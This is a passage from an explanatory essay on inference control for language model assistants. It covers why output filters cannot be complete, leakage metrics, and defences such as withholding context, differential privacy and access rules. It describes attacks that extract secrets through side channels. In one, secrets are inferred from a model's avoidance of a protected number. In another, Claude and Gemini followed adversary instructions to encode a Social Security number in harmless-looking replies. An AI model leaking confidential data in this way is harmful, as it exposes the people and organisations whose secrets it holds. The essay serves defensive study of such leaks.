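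Some personal facts are hard for any reader to infer because they leave few traces. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested models on artificial social media profiles and found income the hardest attribute to infer, with every model scoring below 6 out of 100. GPT-4 had inferred income correctly 62.5% of the time in the study by Staab and colleagues, but that study counted only users whose income a person had already worked out. The newer benchmark also shows that additional information can make an attribute much easier to infer. The average score for inferring someone's sex rose from 18.5 to 92.9 when the models could see pictures as well as text.

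Wrong answers protect a secret only if the reader cannot tell them from right ones. In six of the set-ups with search that Wen and Li tested, 18% to 45% of the proposed names were correct. Among names that the models marked as high or very high confidence, 89% to 97% were correct. A reader can therefore discard most of the wrong names by using the stated confidence. This doesn't work in every set-up. Without search, only 55% of the names that DeepSeek-V4 Flash marked as very high confidence were correct, compared with 99% with search.

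Naming the wrong person also does harm. When a model failed to identify a person whose name was in its search results, it usually named somebody else. If the assistant told the newcomer that Eli works on the chip, Dana's secret would be safe, but a rival firm might start pestering Eli.

Defenders can use the same models, and Li and colleagues show with their rewriting method that this can prevent most identifications. But defenders are at a disadvantage. Thuraisingham had already noted that an owner who tests data with one mining tool learns little about the other tools that users may have. The owner also has to find every dangerous inference before releasing the data, because a reader needs only one.

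### How much worse the problem becomes

The logical impossibility is unchanged, because the proofs already covered every possible reader, including ones far better informed than any model. A reader who knows "if *r*, then *s*" can deduce *s* from *r*, whether that reader is a person, a program or a person with an assistant. Even a very capable model cannot be a perfect leak detector, because a model is a program, and the undecidability theorem implies that any program will give a wrong answer or none on some inputs.

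Readers can now infer secrets more easily, and they succeed more often. Ashby and colleagues wanted owners to estimate how likely someone is to infer a secret and to accept a reasonable risk. That estimate depends on how many readers have the necessary knowledge and how many would make the effort, and assistants increase both. If ten of a company's 500 employees understand chip designers' job titles, only those ten could have guessed Dana's project from her title without an assistant, but all 500 can with one.

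The increase is harder to estimate for an organisation's own secrets, because the measurements concern personal attributes and the identities of people who write online, where public text supplies much of what a reader needs. They justify a much higher estimate for secrets that a reader can work out using general or public knowledge. But they justify little change for a secret that depends on what the colours of a badge mean, until somebody tells the assistant.

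Owners can also now sample part of K. In the 1990s, a company that wanted to know what an outside engineer would infer from its directory had to find one and ask. Now it can ask the assistant its staff use, many times and in many forms, before anyone else sees the directory. This tests that assistant's K<sub>model</sub> directly. The tests don't cover other assistants that staff may have at home, and they don't measure K<sub>user</sub>. But the company can rely on them for most of the general knowledge and use interviews for local facts, such as who has seen Dana's badge and who knows what red means.

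## Limits on filtering a language model's answers

Dana's employer may also want an assistant with information about every project, to help the managers who run them. The project list is then in files the model can retrieve or already in its context, the text it reads before answering. If newcomers use the same assistant, a filter has to determine which answers they may see. The censor in controlled query evaluation had a similar job, but it could test what each of a database's answers would entail. A language model can put a secret into any words, write a program that prints it, or give a harmless-looking answer that depends on it.

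### Judging answers by their meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) describe a filter as a function *f* with a set P of permitted texts. If a text *x* is in P, then *f*(*x*) = *x*. If not, *f* replaces it with a permitted text, such as a refusal. A syntactic filter checks only the characters, for example by blocking every answer that contains "chip". A semantic filter checks the meaning, so it should also block "Dana is designing the thing we announce in June".

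Their undecidability argument concerns answers that are programs. Suppose the filter must block every program that would print Dana's project. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a general test for any property of what programs do, unless all programs have it or none does. For any computation, one can write a program that carries it out and then prints Dana's project. This program prints the project only if the computation finishes, and no test can determine that for every computation. The filter must therefore fail on some programs, just as no leak detector for databases can handle every first-order K.

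Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory and inputs of any length, so it does not technically apply to real systems, as Glukhov and colleagues concede. If answers can have at most 1,000 words, there are finitely many of them, so a complete list of the permitted ones exists and a program could look each answer up. But knowing that the list exists doesn't give anyone a way to compile it. For example, a short program can search for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture and print Dana's project if it finds one, and nobody can classify that program as permitted or forbidden without settling the conjecture. If users may run programs for only a minute, though, the filter can run each one for a minute first and see what it prints. With limits like these, undecidability no longer matters, and the obstacle is the amount of computation that checking requires.

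*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses time-lock puzzles to show that filtering a model's answers can require a prohibitive amount of computation. A time-lock puzzle is a message that a sender can lock quickly but that takes a long, fixed amount of computation to open. If such puzzles exist, then for any harmless model someone could build a counterpart that hides harmful messages in its answers, and no efficient filter could tell the two models apart, even if it ran for longer than the model does.

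Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models they construct may be contrived. Their result also transfers poorly to secrets, because the puzzles in the proof take too long for any practical reader to open. The proof leaves the judgment of harm to the outside world, which it assumes has unlimited time, but a newcomer can't learn what Dana works on from a message they can't read.

### Codes that only the reader knows

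Glukhov and colleagues have another argument, which does cover answers of limited length. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation, such as a cipher, to its answer when a user tells it to.
- The user may know how to reverse the transformation, and the filter does not know which one it is.
- If a text is forbidden, its transformed version is also forbidden for a user who can reverse it.

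Suppose the filter forbids "Dana works on the chip" and permits "The canteen opens at eight". Some reversible transformation swaps the two sentences. When the assistant gives the canteen's opening time, a user who knows the transformation may be reading the forbidden sentence in code, so the filter has to forbid this answer too. The same reasoning applies to every other sentence, so the filter must permit everything or nothing.

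A user who has the code knows a fact of the form "if *r*, then *s*", where *r* is the assistant's answer. Facts of this form also made almost any useful database release unsafe for some possible reader.

But a company that followed this argument would block more answers than it needs to. If the assistant would give the same opening time for the canteen whatever Dana's project was, the answer reveals nothing about her, even to someone who knows a code. An answer leaks information only if it depends on the secret, and a filter cannot determine this from the text of one answer. A filter that also reads the user's instructions might notice the request for a code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their proof does not cover such filters, although these would have to judge arbitrary instructions by their meaning.

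### Permitted answers that add up

Permitted answers can also combine into a forbidden one. In the notation of Glukhov and colleagues, a forbidden text *w* can be written as

*w* = S(*e*<sub>1</sub>, *e*<sub>2</sub>, …, *e*<sub>*n*</sub>),

where each piece *e* is permitted and the structure S says how the pieces fit together. The assistant might tell one user where Dana works and, in another conversation, what red badges mean at Site B. The user has seen her badge and can put the pieces together. A filter that judges each answer separately sees neither the other conversation nor the badge. This is the reason that controlled query evaluation keeps a log, and a log has the same weakness here, because users can compare answers.

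Glukhov and colleagues point out a limit to this argument. Every forbidden sentence consists of permitted letters, but a user who knows which letters to ask for, and in what order, already knows the sentence. Only what the answers add to the user's knowledge should count as a leak, as in complete inference control.

Restricting the assistant to a few approved answers reduces how much information each answer can carry. If the filter permits *m* different answers, each carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *m* bits. A filter that permits only one answer therefore reveals nothing, but it is also useless. A "yes" or "no" carries at most one bit, so 20 such answers can still carry a 20-bit secret. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that a filter that permits even two texts can eventually let any secret through, if the model follows instructions about which one to send.

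Even so, they see some value in short lists of approved templates, such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [Date]". A designer can check every template in advance, which nobody can do for free text. But templates make the assistant much less useful, and checking all the combinations of questions and answers may still take too much work.

### How far an answer moves a reader

Sorting answers into permitted and forbidden ignores those that merely make a secret more likely. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, therefore measure what a conversation does to a reader's beliefs. The reader wants to know the answer to a forbidden question and starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible answer. If the correct answer has probability *p* before the conversation and *p*′ afterwards, the leakage is

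*p*′ × log<sub>2</sub>(*p*′ / *p*) bits.

If several answers are forbidden, the leakage is the sum of this expression over all of them. The logarithm alone would be the same for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as for a rise from 10% to 90%, since both multiply the probability by nine. Multiplying by *p*′ gives 0.03 bits for the first and 2.85 for the second. Unlike Denning and Morgenstern's INFER, the measure does not include anything the reader learns about permitted answers.

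Suppose the assistant is allowed to tell anyone whether Dana is going to a meeting with suppliers. Readers know that nine in ten people on the chip project are going, compared with one in ten of the other staff. A newcomer thinks there is a 10% chance that Dana works on the chip, while Dana's office neighbour puts it at 50%.

| | Newcomer | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Chance before asking | 10% | 50% |
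| Chance after "yes" | 50% | 90% |
| Chance after "no" | 1.2% | 10% |
| Leakage from "yes" | 1.16 bits | 0.76 bits |
| Leakage from "no" | −0.04 bits | −0.23 bits |
| Average leakage | 0.18 bits | 0.27 bits |

A "yes" leaks more to the newcomer because it changes the newcomer's belief more, but the neighbour ends up more certain. The average leakage to the neighbour is also higher, because the neighbour considers a "yes" more likely.

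#### A bound and its price

Glukhov and colleagues want the average leakage to stay below a limit ε for every prior in a stated collection, whichever *k* questions a reader asks. They propose a filter that passes on the model's answer with probability *t* and otherwise sends a blank reply. For a single question,

*t* = ε / (the highest average leakage without the filter),

or 1 if that is smaller. The highest average leakage is the maximum over all questions and all priors in the collection. The proof assumes that a blank reply reveals nothing. The filter therefore has to be just as likely to send one when the question is harmless.

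Let ε be 0.1 bits, and suppose that no question leaks more than the one about the meeting. An owner who considered only the newcomer would choose *t* = 0.1/0.179, or 56%, but the neighbour's average leakage would then be 0.15 bits, well over the limit. An owner who considered both readers would lower *t* to 38%. That is still too high for a reader whose prior is 34%, whose average leakage is 0.30 bits without the filter and 0.11 with it. A bound that holds for the priors the owner has checked may therefore fail for another, even one that lies between them.

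For a yes-or-no secret, the average leakage cannot exceed *p* × log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*), which is never more than 0.531 bits. If *t* is 18.8%, the average for a single question stays below 0.1 bits whatever the reader knows, so the owner needs no list of K. This guarantee holds only on average, and a "yes" that gets through still raises the neighbour's estimate from 50% to 90%.

If blank replies are worthless, the assistant keeps a fraction *t* of its usefulness. At 38%, it would give blank replies to 62% of all questions, including those about the canteen. The bound also weakens as a user asks more questions. Even under favourable assumptions about how the answers are related, the limit for *k* questions is *k*ε. After six questions the limit is 0.6 bits, which guarantees nothing because a yes-or-no secret can't leak that much in any case. A user who asked about the meeting six times would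 have a 94% chance of getting at least one answer.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that no other filter can fully avoid this trade-off. An honest user can learn little about a question closely tied to the secret. For example, somebody booking hotel rooms for the chip team needs nearly the same information as a spy.

#### Bounds that hold for every prior

Some bounds from the theory of information flow still hold when the prior changes. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) describes a theorem that limits leakage to a quantity called min-entropy capacity, no matter how a reader might benefit from a guess. In the example about the meeting, the capacity is log<sub>2</sub>(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits, so an answer can multiply a reader's average chance of guessing correctly by at most 1.8, whatever chance they gave Dana at the start.

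The bound assumes that the figures of nine in ten and one in ten are right for every reader. They are wrong for a colleague who knows that Dana would meet suppliers only if she worked on the chip, because a "yes" then shows that she does. To rely on the bound, the owner needs to know how readers will interpret an answer, but not what they believe beforehand.

### What a model avoids saying

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, measured how much a model's harmless answers depend on a secret in its context. They define a predicate inference game, where a predicate is a statement about the context that is either true or false:

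1. A challenger chooses a model and gives it a context that contains a secret.
2. An adversary sends the model a fixed number of prompts from an allowed set and reads the answers.
3. The adversary guesses whether the predicate is true, for example whether the first digit of a secret code is 7.

The adversary knows which model is deployed, what kind of context the model has and how long the secret is. It can also question the public version of the model beforehand, using secrets it chooses, to learn how they affect the answers. The adversary sees only text and does not need the exact instructions given to the deployed model. The attack works only if those instructions single out the value to protect, rather than just asking the model to be discreet.

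The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They gave each model a random number and told it to keep the number secret. The models refused all 160 direct requests for it. The researchers then asked the models for harmless things, such as lists of random numbers, and trained small language models to infer the secret number from the answers.

The researchers recovered two-digit secrets in full every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, they recovered the whole number 82% of the time from Claude and 44% from Gemini, compared with a one in 10,000 chance for a blind guess. With eight digits, they got 41% of the digits right for Gemini, compared with 10% by chance. They found no measurable leakage from GPT-5.4 nano or Grok 4.1 Fast at four digits or more. These figures are for the best combination of prompt and method for each model, so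 a typical attempt would do worse.

The likely explanation is that models avoid the number they are protecting. A model with the secret 37 includes 37 in its random lists less often than other numbers, and this becomes noticeable over many lists. Across the eight models, those that avoided the secret more also leaked more, although this mostly reflects a difference between the leaky models and the others. Stronger warnings could increase the leakage. The researchers recovered 64% of Claude Opus 4.6's digits when a long formal policy protected the secret, but only 5% when the instruction was a single short line. Binns had warned of a similar problem in databases, where users who notice a missing entry may infer that it is sensitive.

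A filter that checks one answer at a time cannot detect this. If all two-digit numbers are equally likely, a list of 20 will omit any given number 82% of the time, so a list without 37 is not suspicious.

#### Ordinary requests

Few people ask an assistant for lists of random numbers, and requests for creative writing revealed almost nothing in the main experiment. The researchers therefore ran another test with 178 real requests from a public collection of conversations. The secret was a single digit. They deleted every digit from the answers, then tried to infer the secret from the answers' length, style and embeddings, which represent their meaning.

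| Model | Correct, from length | Correct, from style | Correct, from embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 33% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51% | 33% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 36% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 38% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26% | 20% | 20% |

Random guessing would identify the digit 10% of the time. Each figure is based on only 80 test cases, but for every model, at least one method identified the digit significantly more often than chance. No filter could have found the secret in these texts, because they contained no digits.

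The leak is smaller for facts that are not numbers. Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 stored notes about a user, then trained an adversary to infer from the model's emails and other texts which notes the model had received. At a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, the adversary detected 14% of the notes that were present. A language model that looked for the notes' content in the text detected 8%. In one case, the adversary detected a note saying that the user had read two books on adoption, even though the email never mentioned this. The test measured only whether the model had seen each of 15 facts about one person, so it is weak evidence about a secret like Dana's.

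In the last experiment, the adversary sent an assistant instructions to encode a Social Security number in a harmless-looking feature of its replies. Claude Opus 4.6 revealed the first digit in 68 of 70 trials and the other eight digits in 52 of those 68. Gemini 3.1 Pro revealed the first digit in 62 of 70 trials and the other eight in 29 of those 62. Current models can therefore follow at least some of the codes that the 2023 argument assumes. Claude also wrote out the number openly in 69 trials, so a simple text filter could have stopped most of its leaks, but Gemini never wrote the number openly.

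#### Knowing the model

The adversary in the game learns facts such as "this model avoids the number it is protecting". These facts do not come from the company's system, so they are part of K, just like the meaning of a red badge. They also let the adversary draw inferences from what it sees. For example, someone who knows how the model behaves can treat a list without 37 as evidence that 37 is the protected number, while most readers would learn nothing from the omission.

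This part of K is unusually easy to acquire. Anyone can pay to question a public model, whereas a reader has to meet someone from the company to learn about a badge. Fairoze and colleagues put the cost of learning to read two-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6 at about $54, and four-digit secrets at about $5,000. A reader can then use the knowledge against every organisation that uses the same model, and some of it also applies to other models.

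A company can buy the same outside knowledge as an attacker and, before deploying an assistant, use it to test whether a secret can be recovered from the assistant's answers. It could never run such a test for everything its staff have seen around the office. As with any test that uses a stand-in for the real reader, failing to recover the secret shows only that this method failed.

### Keeping the secret out of the context

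The surest remedy is to keep the secret out of the model's context. If the context contains neither Dana's project nor anything that depends on it, the model's answers have the same probabilities whatever her project is. The answers therefore cannot reveal more about it than the permitted data and the model's general knowledge already imply, even through avoidance, codes or combined questions.

The guarantee fails if the company has trained the model on documents that name her project. It also depends on removing every trace of the secret, which is hard in ordinary text. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that paraphrased court judgments containing names, dates and case numbers. An attacker tried to pick the true details out of five candidates. The attacker succeeded 63% of the time when the model had seen the full judgment and 28% when it had seen a version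 without those details, compared with 20% for blind guessing. The remaining text may account for some of the difference between 28% and 20%, since a judgment can hint at a date without stating it.

Thareja and colleagues also offer a compromise between giving a model the secret and withholding it. For each word or part of a word, their method runs the model once with the sensitive details and once without. It then mixes the two sets of probabilities, keeping the mixture within a fixed distance of the probabilities produced without the details. This is a form of differential privacy, and *InvisibleInk* (2025) aims for a similar guarantee for generated text. Thareja and colleagues' method suits the problem that Fairoze and colleagues found because it limits how much the answer's probabilities can depend on the secret, regardless of what the words mean.

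So far the compromise achieves little more than withholding does. The attacker's success rate was 26–29%, and the paraphrasing model recovered less than a tenth of the accuracy lost when the details were missing. The formal guarantee is also weak. Over a whole document, ε was at least 16, and e<sup>16</sup> is almost nine million, so the guarantee alone does not rule out a reader going from near-ignorance to near-certainty. The guarantee also covers only details marked as sensitive, and a standard marking tool missed about 4% of them.

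Withholding means that the assistant can no longer help anyone with the chip project. A company can reduce this loss by giving each user's assistant only what that user may read. In their 2023 paper, Glukhov and colleagues propose access rules for systems of models, tools and files. They designed these rules mainly to stop unauthorised changes to information, but they say that designers can adapt the framework to confidentiality. The company could do this by applying the Bell–LaPadula rules to its assistants. A manager's assistant could then read the project list, but a newcomer's could not. The rules also forbid writing to a lower level. This matters because if the manager's assistant reads the list and then drafts an email to the newcomer, the draft may depend on the list even if it never mentions the chip.

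Under these rules, the company no longer has to filter answers for the newcomer, but it still has to decide what the newcomer's assistant may read. The assistant may read the directory, which lists Dana as a physical design engineer. It can explain what that job involves even if it has never had access to her project.
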